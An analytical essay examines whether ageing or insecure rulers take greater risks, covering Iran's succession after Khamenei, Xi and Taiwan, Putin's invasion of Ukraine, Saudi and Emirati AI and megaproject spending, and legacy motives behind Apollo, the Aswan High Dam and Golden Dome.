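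Later reports give the new leader a larger role, at least formally. A statement attributed to him says that he had held a different view "in principle" about talks with Washington but approved them after President Masoud Pezeshkian gave him assurances, according to DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026). In November, Pezeshkian said that the leader had told officials to seek a negotiated end to the state of "neither war nor peace". Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* adds that the security council's decisions take effect only once he confirms them, and that no one has announced the use of the constitution's procedure for an incapacitated leader. But ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that Pezeshkian has spoken of difficulty communicating with him.

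Mojtaba Khamenei's situation is close to that of the captive king Post and Robins described. But their ailing rulers had built their own authority before they came to depend on a court, while he owes his position to the men around him. The orders issued in his name are inconsistent, which could be because different officials are issuing them, although a leader who was really in charge might also threaten and negotiate at the same time.

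Military policy has become bolder since the handover. In the opinion article *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, Isfahani (2026) writes that the elder Khamenei had limited missile range to 2,000 kilometres and issued a religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction. On 20 March, Iran fired two missiles towards the US-British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, although the government denied it. Isfahani attributes the launch to commanders acting for an absent leader. On 31 October, the new leader's website published a directive to answer any threat "with no geographical limit". In September, a political adviser to Mojtaba Khamenei said that Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu lost power, according to Iran International's *Iran will keep Hormuz closed until Trump falls from power* (2026).

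The nuclear limit has weakened in public debate, but Iran has not formally dropped it. *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts called a review of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity". Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi says that the doctrine is unchanged and that Russia and China oppose any change. The new leader has issued no decree to overturn his father's ruling, according to *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (The Times of Israel). But he inherited a stockpile of highly enriched uranium that could be used for a bomb, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted when he took over.

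The war and the succession began on the same day, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. An attack on its nuclear sites would give any government a reason to want a deterrent, and the Assembly of Experts cited foreign threats as its own reason. The succession probably removed a restraint, because the ban on nuclear weapons rested on the elder Khamenei's personal religious authority and, according to one of Hafezi and McDowall's sources, he had been able to rein in the Guards. An analysis in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, adds that his son's silence has let hardliners argue openly for the bomb. But the Guards' power had been growing for decades, and one analyst told Reuters in April that the new leadership wanted to avoid a return to full-scale war.

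The father's age explains little of this. A 60-year-old supreme leader killed in the same strike, with no heir in place, would also have left the post vacant in the middle of the war.

### China

In March 2018, China's legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to two. The change mattered mainly as a signal, because Xi's power comes from leading the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission, and neither post had a formal limit. By convention, though, his two predecessors had stepped aside, and senior leaders aged 68 or over had retired at party congresses. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022, at 69. He will be 74 at the next congress, due in the autumn of 2027.

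Earlier Chinese leaders signaled their successors in advance. Hu Jintao joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, ten years before he became leader, and Xi joined five years before. Nobody on the committee that took office in 2022 has had a similar role as heir apparent, and its youngest member was already 60. Xi may be avoiding the crown-prince problem by keeping every colleague too old or too weak to replace him. If he picks a successor in 2027, he would be 79 at the end of a five-year apprenticeship.

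Some analysts infer from Xi Jinping's age and from statements by him and US officials that he wants to take Taiwan while he can still receive the credit, which would make war more likely. Xi has said that the dispute should not pass from generation to generation, and he treats unification as part of the "national rejuvenation" that he wants China to complete by 2049. William Burns, as director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. No published Chinese document gives Xi's age or reputation as a reason to act by a particular date.

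Whether Xi's age gives him a reason to invade Taiwan sooner depends on whether he needs to take it under his own rule. Suppose that an invasion now had a 40 percent chance of success, that ten more years of preparation would raise it to 60 percent, and that Xi had an even chance of still being in power by then. If he valued only a success under his own rule, waiting would give him a 30 percent chance of one, so he would do better to invade now. If he were just as content for a successor to succeed, waiting would give him a 60 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the consequences of failure, which could be the strongest reason for a ruler with an established reputation not to try.

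Several facts count against the idea that Xi's age is rushing him to take Taiwan. His own deadline is 2049, when he would be about 96, so a successor could meet it. Chinese leaders also spoke urgently about Taiwan long before he took power. In 1980, Deng Xiaoping, then 75, named unification as one of the main tasks of the decade, but he did not attack. He was still willing to use force at that age, since he had sent the army into Vietnam a year earlier. He could expect to win a limited border war, but his navy could not have carried an invasion across the Taiwan Strait.

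Xi's dealings with his generals could make him more or less likely to order an amphibious operation. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the armed forces, after a long series of other purges. A ruler who doubts his commanders has reason to delay such a difficult operation. But the purges also leave fewer senior officers who could tell him that a plan would fail. A short time horizon, taken alone, would favour waiting, since sanctions and casualties would come before any gains.

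On balance, a change in China's chances of military success, or a move by Taiwan towards formal independence, would be a better warning of a Chinese attack than Xi's advancing age. His age would become more informative if he began to describe unification as something he personally had to complete.

### Russia

Russia's constitution would have required Putin to leave the presidency in 2024. In the summer of 2020, voters approved amendments, with 78 percent in favour by the official count, that disregarded his earlier terms and let him stand twice more, so he could stay until 2036, when he would be 83. That June, Putin said that without the change, officials would stop working normally within about two years and start looking for possible successors. He was describing the coordination problem from an incumbent's perspective, and he dealt with it by removing the 2024 limit instead of choosing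 an heir. If he died, the prime minister would become acting president until an election, but no potential candidate is recognized as his successor.

Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight months before he turned 70. The case that he acted from historical ambition rests mostly on his public statements. In July 2021, he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In June 2022, he compared himself to Peter the Great, who, he said, had taken back land from Sweden rather than conquered it. Some observers add that he spent much of the pandemic in isolation, thinking about history. They infer that he was ageing and wanted to use his remaining time to restore what he thought Russia had lost.

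The statements are good evidence that Putin cared about history, but they do little to show that age made him act. He went to war with Georgia in 2008, at 55, and seized Crimea in 2014, at 61, so he was willing to use force against neighbours long before old age. He may also have concluded from his success in Crimea that the consequences were bearable. Rumours that he is fatally ill have not been publicly confirmed, and Burns said in July 2022 that, as far as the CIA could tell, Putin was "entirely too healthy". The amendments had also allowed him up to 14 more years in office, and he has since backed state research into slowing ageing, which hardly suggests that he has accepted having little time left.

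Other explanations account better for the timing of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer blames NATO expansion and Ukraine's growing military ties with the West. His critics reply that Ukraine had no prospect of joining NATO soon, and that Putin's demands went well beyond neutrality. Many of them think he feared losing political control of Ukraine. In 2021 its government closed television channels linked to his ally Viktor Medvedchuk and charged Medvedchuk with treason. On both accounts, Putin thought that waiting would make his position worse, and a ruler of 50 could have reached the same conclusion. The small force he sent towards Kyiv suggests that he expected the government to collapse within days. If so, he thought the invasion was much less risky than it was.

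Putin's long tenure probably contributed to that mistake more than his age did. By 2022 he had held power for over 22 years, and few people around him could safely contradict him. Three days before the invasion, he had members of his security council say on television whether Russia should recognize two separatist regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly and corrected him.

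## Gulf heirs and their technology programmes

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, unlike China and Russia, have named heirs. Both heirs are in their forties, and both states are spending heavily on AI. Commentators often explain the Saudi spending as a young prince's search for legitimacy in the eyes of the royal family and the public. That explanation fits Mohammed bin Salman's rise to power and his most extravagant building projects, but it fits the AI investments less well because Abu Dhabi made similar investments earlier, under an older ruler whose position was already secure.

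### How Mohammed bin Salman became the heir

From 1953 to 2015, the Saudi throne passed from one son of the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, to another. By 2015 the surviving brothers were old, and the family would soon have to choose among the founder's many grandsons, who had no settled order of precedence. King Salman, who took the throne that January at 79, made his own son heir within two and a half years.

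| Date | Event | Mohammed bin Salman's age |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Salman becomes king and makes him defence minister and head of a new economic council | 29 |
| March 2015 | A Saudi-led coalition starts bombing Yemen | 29 |
| April 2015 | Salman replaces his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince with a nephew, Mohammed bin Nayef, 55, and makes his son deputy | 29 |
| April 2016 | The prince announces Vision 2030, a plan to reduce dependence on oil | 30 |
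| June 2017 | Salman removes Mohammed bin Nayef and makes his son crown prince | 31 |
| October 2017 | The prince announces Neom, a new city and economic zone | 32 |
| November 2017 | Saudi authorities detain princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel | 32 |

The prince had displaced an uncle and a cousin who was an experienced interior minister. Relatives could reasonably complain that he owed everything to his father. He also faced a young public. In the 2022 census, 63 percent of Saudi citizens were under 30, far too many for the state to employ in the kind of comfortable government jobs it had given their parents. Visible achievements might therefore help him with both his family and the public.

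Suppose a modest programme would give a Gulf heir a 70 percent chance of ruling for 40 years, and a spectacular one an 80 percent chance. The extra 10 points add four years to his expected rule, so he might choose the spectacular programme even if he expected it to lose money. His motive for doing so should weaken once rivals can no longer remove him.

In November 2017, when he was 32, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman that he was in a hurry because life is short and he wanted to see the results himself. Evidently a leader can feel short of time without being old, though in explaining his haste to a journalist the prince was also presenting himself as a reformer. His government has since funded research into slowing ageing.

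Intervening in Yemen is the most dangerous decision that analysts attribute to the prince's need to prove himself. The New York Times reported in 2016 that he had launched the war without coordinating fully with the other security services. However, an older defence minister might well have intervened too. The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, had seized the capital and were advancing on Aden, and several other Arab governments joined the campaign. Saudi forces had also bombed the Houthis in 2009, when King Abdullah was in his eighties. The prince's inexperience could better explain why the government expected a short campaign and was still fighting seven years later.

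King Salman is now 90. The Royal Court announced medical tests at a Riyadh hospital on 16 January 2026 but gave no reason, according to a statement published by the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In August, the king renewed the cabinet for another four years, with his son Mohammed bin Salman as prime minister and every minister in the same post, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The crown prince therefore looks set to succeed his father, but it is unclear who would follow him. He is 41 and has no publicly named heir. Under a 2017 rule, a king who is a grandson of the founder cannot choose a crown prince from his own branch of the family, so Mohammed bin Salman would have to change the rule to leave the throne to a son.

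### Vision 2030 and Neom

Vision 2030 set many ordinary economic targets, and the government has met some of them. Unemployment among Saudi citizens, which the plan aimed to cut from 11.6 percent to 7 percent by 2030, fell to 7 percent at the end of 2024. The share of women in the labour force passed its 30 percent target years early. If the prince needed to satisfy young Saudis, these results probably helped him more than Neom, which few of them have visited.

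Neom covers about 26,500 square kilometres in north-west Saudi Arabia. Financial Express' *From futuristic megacity to major reset* describes a plan with about $500 billion in expected capital spending and separate tax laws, labour laws and courts. The best-known part is The Line, a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. In 2022, the crown prince said that more than a million people would live there by 2030 and nine million by 2045, according to Khaleej Times' *Some Neom projects have been delayed, not cancelled, says Saudi PIF chief* (2026).

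Almost nobody in the Saudi system could refuse Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He chairs Neom, the Public Investment Fund (PIF) that owns it, and the economic council that oversees the fund. Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament, and the king has shown no sign of overruling his son. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an internal audit had found evidence that some managers deliberately manipulated Neom's finances, using unrealistic assumptions in their business plans to cover rising costs. If the report is right, the crown prince was making decisions based on figures his own staff had distorted.

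Outside investors were free to refuse to fund The Line, and most did because they doubted it was feasible. *Saudi Pangkas Ambisi Proyek Kota Futuristis Neom, Fokus Beralih ke Profit* (2026), an Indonesian article based on reporting by The Times, puts the project's expected cost at about $1 trillion. Half was supposed to come from private and foreign sources, but that money did not arrive. Neom's chief executive lost his job in 2024 after the opening of Sindalah, a yachting resort. The Independent's *Why it could be the end of The Line* reports that Sindalah opened three years late and well over budget, and was still the only part of Neom to have opened.

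His successor, Aiman al-Mudaifer, reviewed the whole project. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* that, as a result of the review, Neom has postponed The Line, its Red Sea tourist resorts and new investment in the mountain resort of Trojena until after 2030. Executives had hoped for 1.5 million residents by 2030, but lowered that to 300,000 and then to 100,000 at most. Neom still plans to spend about $3 billion on Oxagon, an industrial city whose Red Sea port has become more valuable since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

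The retreat continued in October, when Reuters reported that the government was dropping plans for a $2.5 billion World Cup stadium at Neom (*Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue*, Gulf Times, 2026). PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, had insisted in April that Neom had cancelled nothing. But he also described finishing The Line by 2030 as "good to have" and "not a must have", a much weaker commitment than the crown prince's forecast of a million residents.

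### Humain and the move to data centres

The prince launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, in May 2025 and chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops an Arabic language model called Allam. It aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

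Humain's firm commitments are much smaller than these targets. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that 100 megawatts are under construction at Oxagon. The cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take up to half of that, starting in late 2027. Humain's expanded agreement with the American chipmaker Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts of computing, less than 3 percent of the 2030 target, although Humain has other suppliers. Humain has also raised its 2027 target to 1.7 gigawatts.

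Humain's funding comes mostly from other parts of the Saudi state. On 1 November 2026, the oil company Aramco bought 49 percent of Humain for $2.6 billion and PIF kept the rest. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM for *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) that the kingdom may be combining its energy, finance and technology institutions behind one industry. He said the deal could also mean that Humain is struggling to attract private money, in which case it moves risk from one state body to another without proving that the business works. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that a state infrastructure fund lent another $667 million the same month. That loan fits the second reading slightly better.

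Humain still faces checks that Neom lacked. Its executives plan to sign customers first and use the contracts to raise loans and outside investment, so a shortage of customers should slow construction. According to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), they are also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will want to see accounts. Above all, Humain needs advanced American chips, so the US government can stop the expansion by withholding export licences.

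### Who runs Abu Dhabi's AI programme

The ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, is by custom president of the United Arab Emirates. Mohamed bin Zayed has held both posts since 2022, but he had run the government since his half-brother Khalifa had a stroke in 2014. AI is mainly the responsibility of his brother Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser. Tahnoon controls G42, an AI company founded in 2018, and chairs the investment company MGX, which G42 and the state fund Mubadala created in 2024. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes how MGX has since bought stakes in competing AI developers.

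During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42 is building the first 1 GW, a $30 billion project named Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

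War has since changed the design. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources said that officials now expect to spread the remaining 4 GW across several sites, some underground or inside mountains. G42 maintains that work is going as planned. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state AI company said that construction never stopped and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) is more cautious and notes that everything beyond the first phase exists only on paper. At full load, the complete campus would raise the country's electricity consumption by about a quarter.

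Abu Dhabi's heir plays a smaller part in technology programmes than his Saudi counterpart. Mohamed bin Zayed made his son Khaled crown prince in 2023, passing over his own brothers, including Tahnoon. The Indian newspaper Navarashtra, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mohamed has moved about $260 billion in assets to Khaled. According to Iran's Young Journalists Club, the assets went from a state holding company that Tahnoon had controlled to a new fund under Khaled. The Iranian outlet is hostile to the Emirates and presents the transfer as part of a family struggle, so its account of the motives deserves little weight.

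Mohamed bin Zayed probably does not regard AI mainly as a way to build up his heir, Khaled, because he has not given him the AI companies. Khaled's uncle Tahnoon still chaired an MGX board meeting in October 2026, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). Khaled does receive some of the credit. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November he attended the signing of a partnership between OpenAI, G42 and the national oil company ADNOC. Leaving AI with Tahnoon may also be a way to keep a powerful relative content.

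Inside Abu Dhabi, only the president can clearly overrule Tahnoon. The stronger limits on him come from the US government, which controls the supply of chips, and from Iran, which can strike the data centres.

### Legitimacy and its rivals

Under the legitimacy explanation, the Saudi heir should have taken the greatest financial risks while he was least secure. His announcement of Neom fits, since it came four months after he became crown prince and less than two weeks before the detentions. But he introduced The Line in 2021 and its mirrored design in 2022, when his main rivals had been out of power for years. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel for much of the first half of 2022, and the cuts came after prices fell and budget deficits grew. The size of his projects followed oil revenue more closely than threats to his position.

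Ali Shihabi, a Saudi commentator who has served on Neom's advisory board, defends the cuts as a strength in Arab News' *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026). He has an interest in the project's reputation, but the cuts are still relevant to the prince's motives. A ruler who depended on The Line for his survival would have found it hard to stop, but the prince stopped without visible trouble at home. The legitimacy explanation is consistent with this if he no longer needed to prove himself by 2026, but it would then explain only the launch of Neom in 2017 and not that of Humain in 2025.

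Data centres are also a poor way to satisfy young people who want work, because these projects need many builders for a few years and then only a small permanent staff. Humain might add to the prince's reputation abroad as a modernizer, but a prince concerned about unemployment could create more jobs by spending the same money on tourism or manufacturing.

The desire to diversify away from oil explains why both governments invest in something new. Saudi governments have listed diversification as a goal since the 1970s, under kings of all ages, and the price collapse of 2014 to 2016 made it urgent just as the prince rose. But diversification does not explain the scale or shape of The Line, since reducing dependence on oil does not require a building 170 kilometres long. Data centres are a more natural choice for countries with cheap energy and plenty of capital, though Humain, with Aramco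 as its second-largest owner, still depends on oil for much of its money.

The terms of the Emirati agreement are hard to explain without considering the country's relationship with the United States. A ruler who wanted only prestige at home or non-oil income had no reason to give up Chinese partners or pay for data centres in America. MGX plans to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio into US projects. Emirati leaders may hope that the United States will defend a country that holds so much American computing equipment. According to the Reuters report, Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The site's American connection has also given Iran a reason to threaten it.

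Financial return best explains MGX's investments. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, MGX made a paper gain of roughly $20 billion on the first day, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares fell about 8.5 percent the next day, which would have removed at least $1.7 billion, so the final profit is uncertain. MGX's board had already discussed selling some holdings to return cash to its investors early, which a buyer mainly seeking glory would have less reason to do.

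Several of these motives probably operate together, and there is not enough public evidence to separate them fully. Money and the alliance with Washington explain most of what Abu Dhabi's leaders have done. A desire for legitimacy is a more convincing explanation for the Saudi prince's early haste than for his current AI programme.

### Older rulers who made similar bets

In the Emirates alone, older, established rulers have started several grand technology projects, which suggests that a young heir's insecurity is not the main cause of such projects in the Gulf.

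| Ruler | Project | Age at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid bin Saeed, Dubai | Jebel Ali port, 1976 | About 64 | Opened in 1979 and became one of the world's busiest ports |
| Khalifa bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi | Barakah nuclear power plant, contract signed in 2009 | 61 | All four reactors in operation by 2024 |
| Mohammed bin Rashid, Dubai | Emirati Mars mission, announced in 2014 | 65 | Reached Mars orbit in 2021 |
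| Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi | MGX, 2024 | 63 | Large paper gains by late 2026 |

When Rashid ordered the construction of Jebel Ali, critics called it far too large for Dubai's trade. He had ruled since 1958 and had nothing to prove to his family. Mohammed bin Rashid had named his son Hamdan as crown prince six years before he announced the Mars mission. He was also willing to risk a great deal of money. In December 2009, when he was 60, Dubai needed $10 billion from Abu Dhabi to rescue state companies that had borrowed too much for property projects. Intelligence Online's *Derrière l'éloignement d'un responsable dubaïote, l'accélération du processus de transmission du pouvoir* (2026) cites sources close to the government who say that Mohammed, now 77, has dismissed a senior adviser to make room for his sons. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia similarly gave his name, at about 81, to a new city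 planned for two million people. More than a decade later, it had only several thousand residents.

But Abu Dhabi's own history gives the legitimacy explanation some support. In the mid-1960s its ruler, Shakhbut, was about 60 and reluctant to spend the new oil income. According to a Persian summary of a book by Matthew Cole, Shakhbut's younger brother Zayed, then in his late forties, promised the British that he would develop oilfields and infrastructure faster if they helped remove Shakhbut. British forces surrounded the palace in 1966, and Zayed took over without bloodshed. He had displaced an older ruler and needed results to justify it, much as Mohammed bin Salman did half a century later.

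The table cannot show how often older rulers take such risks, since it leaves out those who didn't. Khalifa's case is also ambiguous, since Mohamed bin Zayed, 13 years younger, already had great influence in 2009. But the examples show that a ruler can take such risks without being young or having an insecure succession. All these rulers had oil income or could borrow, and few people could refuse them.

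### Financial risk and safety risk

A government that buys chips and builds data centres could lose its money if customers do not come, newer chips make its own uncompetitive within a few years, or a missile destroys the building. Those losses would fall mainly on the state and its citizens. The danger from advanced AI depends on what developers train, how carefully they test it and when they release it. At Stargate UAE, companies such as OpenAI will make most of those decisions. A ruler could pay for five gigawatts and still insist on strict testing, so the size of his budget does not show how much risk of catastrophe he would accept.

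Investment can still affect safety indirectly. MGX helped lead funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI in 2026, and also invested in Elon Musk's xAI. More capital lets developers build more powerful systems sooner, which may leave less time to test them. MGX owns shares in all three companies, so it has little reason to urge one to cut corners to beat the others, but it gains if the whole industry grows quickly.

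OpenAI has delayed its public share sale until at least 2027, citing its work on safety. Emirati funds, including MGX, were nevertheless discussing an investment of up to $10 billion, according to Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*. The delay had evidently not driven them away, but this is limited evidence of their patience, because they might respond differently to a pause that threatened the value of shares they already owned.

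The rulers' attitudes would matter more directly if Humain or G42 began training models as powerful as those of the leading American companies. The crown prince chairs Humain and Tahnoon controls G42, so either could order a release over his engineers' objections. The Neom audit suggests that the engineers might not object at all, since managers who disguised the cost of a building from the prince could also play down a failed safety test.

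## Grand technology projects and the evidence for legacy motives

People who attribute huge projects such as Neom to a ruler's wish to be remembered rarely say what evidence would prove them wrong. Three famous or expensive projects support this explanation less than their scale suggests. In private, John F. Kennedy defended the Moon landing as a way to beat the Soviet Union. Gamal Abdel Nasser's dam at Aswan met an urgent need for water and electricity. The deadline for Donald Trump's missile shield matches the end of his term, but the shield also has a military purpose. A wish to be remembered can also make a leader more cautious, as it may have when Ronald Reagan turned to arms control.

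### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of a legacy motive would be what the leader said in private. Leaders often talk about history in public because it flatters both their audience and themselves. A remark to advisers during an argument about money is harder to dismiss as a performance, although a leader who keeps a diary or records his own meetings may still be speaking with future biographers in mind.

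A deadline tied to the leader's term or expected lifetime is also evidence of a legacy motive, particularly if engineers would have chosen a later date. This evidence is stronger when a president cannot run again, because one who faces re-election wants results in time to win votes.

A leader's name on a project is weaker evidence of a legacy motive, because flatterers or successors may have put it there. Lyndon Johnson, for example, named NASA's Florida launch centre for Kennedy a week after the assassination.

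The last sign is a willingness to accept losses that strategy doesn't explain. This is the hardest to establish, because a researcher first has to work out what the project was worth to the country and to the leader's political survival.

The basilica at Yamoussoukro in Ivory Coast is a strong case for a legacy motive, because no military or economic purpose explains building a church so large for its town. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny started building it in his home town in 1985, when he was 79. Good Authority describes it as a replica of Saint Peter's in Rome, but 30 metres taller, and says that by some estimates it doubled the national debt. One of its stained-glass windows includes a portrait of him.

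The evidence for the three technology projects is more mixed:

| Sign | Apollo | Aswan High Dam | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Mostly about beating the Soviet Union | Little available | None known |
| Deadline set by term or lifetime | Possible in 1961, unlikely by 1963 | No | Yes |
| Leader's name | Only on the launch centre, after his death | On the reservoir | No |
| Losses that strategy does not explain | Few | Few | Possibly |

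### Kennedy and Apollo

Kennedy was 43 when he asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth six weeks earlier. If Kennedy had a legacy motive, old age did not cause it, though his chronic illness may have made him feel short of time.

On 21 November 1962, Kennedy recorded a meeting about whether to spend roughly $440 million more to bring the planned Moon landing forward from October to May 1967. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* (prepared by Dwayne Day), NASA administrator James Webb calls the landing one of the agency's top priorities, and Kennedy insists that it is the top priority. Kennedy said that other space research could wait six or nine months, but that reaching the Moon six months after the Soviet Union would be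 very serious. He told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought the only justification for spending so much so quickly was to show that the United States had started behind the Soviet Union and overtaken it.

The president said this privately during an argument about money, and he gave a strategic motive. NASA's *Background and Analysis* describes the statement as consistent with his 1961 decision, which was meant to demonstrate American power after Gagarin's flight. The statement doesn't rule out personal ambition, since a victory over the Soviet Union would have improved his reputation as well as the country's.

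The motive for the deadline is also ambiguous. *The Moon and Man at 50* reports that an early draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. He loosened the date because he worried it would be too hard to meet. But 1967 would also have fallen within a second Kennedy term, so the date alone does not show whether he was thinking about the Soviet Union or himself.

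By September 1963, budget cuts threatened to delay the landing until after Kennedy left office. On a tape described by the JFK Library (2011), he asked Webb whether the landing would happen "in our period" if he were re-elected, and Webb said no. The National Coalition for History interprets the question as concern about his legacy. But much of the conversation was about the 1964 election. Kennedy complained that he would have to defend the programme during the campaign with no new flights to show, and that without a military use the landing looked like "a stunt".

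Kennedy still wanted to keep the programme. The historian John Logsdon, who listened to the whole recording, argues in The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) that Kennedy was looking for ways to protect Apollo from its critics. Kennedy persisted after learning that he would probably no longer be president when the astronauts landed, so being in office that day was evidently not essential to him. He could still expect some credit for starting the programme.

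Kennedy was also willing to share the achievement. Ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested a joint mission when he met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna, and he proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. NASA sees these offers as part of a search for a way out of the commitment, but Logsdon doubts this, at least for 1963. Either way, the offers count against the idea that Kennedy mainly wanted a personal triumph, unless he thought later generations would admire a joint landing even more.

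At the 1962 meeting, Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, told Kennedy that almost every NASA programme had cost two to three times its first estimate. Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, had taken 39 months to complete its mission instead of the planned 18 to 24. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, warned that nobody knew what the lunar surface was like and that a landing could end in disaster.

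Webb had first told Congress that the lunar programme would cost $20 billion to $40 billion, but at the meeting he assured Kennedy that it would cost less than $20 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the final cost at $25.8 billion, well above what Webb told the president but within the range he had given Congress. Spending up to the first landing comes to about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, according to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026).

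Kennedy's deadline influenced safety testing after his death. In 1963, a new manager, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. To save time, he had engineers test all parts of the Saturn V rocket together and cut the planned uncrewed flights from six to three, of which NASA flew only two. The rocket worked, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, but three astronauts had died in a capsule fire on the launch pad in January 1967. Logsdon notes that by then the assassination had turned Apollo into a memorial, which politicians criticized less strongly. A leader's deadline can therefore affect how much risk engineers accept even when he is no longer alive to benefit.

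### Nasser and the Aswan High Dam

Nasser was 34 when he and other officers seized power in Egypt in July 1952. Within months, their government adopted a plan for a huge dam across the Nile at Aswan. Like many new regimes, it needed a visible achievement. But the engineer Adrian Daninos had already promoted the dam in the 1940s, and Egypt's growing population depended on a river whose flow varied greatly from year to year.

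The main alternative to the Aswan High Dam was to store water in several reservoirs further up the Nile, as the British hydrologist Harold Hurst had proposed. Less water would have evaporated there than in the desert heat at Aswan, but other governments would have controlled Egypt's supply. Nasser therefore had a strategic reason to prefer a single dam on Egyptian territory, even if he also liked the idea of a monument. A remark often attributed to him compares the dam to a pyramid for the living.

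Nasser took one very large risk connected with the Aswan High Dam. In July 1956, the United States withdrew its offer to help finance the dam. A week later, he nationalized the Suez Canal and announced that its revenue would pay for construction, which led to the Suez crisis. But nationalization also ended foreign control of the canal, a goal many Egyptians had held for decades, so it is impossible to know how much of the risk he took for the sake of the dam.

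The Soviet Union then provided loans and engineers. Work on the dam began in January 1960, ended in July 1970 and cost about $1 billion. Nasser had no fixed term, and he and the Soviet engineers had settled the schedule long before his heart attack in 1969. He died two months after the work ended. His successor, Anwar Sadat, inaugurated the dam the following January, on what would have been Nasser's 53rd birthday. Egyptians call the reservoir Lake Nasser.

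Egyptian critics of the plan had warned about evaporation and the loss of silt, and both problems occurred. When Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile's water in 1959, they expected the reservoir to lose 10 billion of the river's 84 billion cubic metres a year, mostly to evaporation. Silt that had fertilized Egyptian fields now settles behind the dam. The reservoir also displaced about 100,000 people, mostly Nubians. But the dam protected Egypt from the severe droughts of the 1980s and at first generated about half of its electricity. Strzepek and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the steadier water supply had added at least 2.7 percent to Egypt's national income in 1997. A project can therefore be worth building even if it carries a ruler's name and its planners ignored serious warnings.

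### Trump and Golden Dome

Trump ordered work on a national missile defence system in January 2025, in the first week of his second term, when he was 78. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he initially priced it at $175 billion and said it would be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

The Constitution prevents Trump from winning a third term, so this deadline cannot help him get re-elected. It is therefore better evidence of a legacy motive than Kennedy's deadline. Trump has also said that the shield will finish what Reagan started in the 1980s. But an end-of-term deadline also has practical uses, because it puts pressure on contractors and a later president would find it harder to cancel a system that already worked. Trump has also not named the shield after himself, though he announced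 a Trump class of battleships in December 2025.

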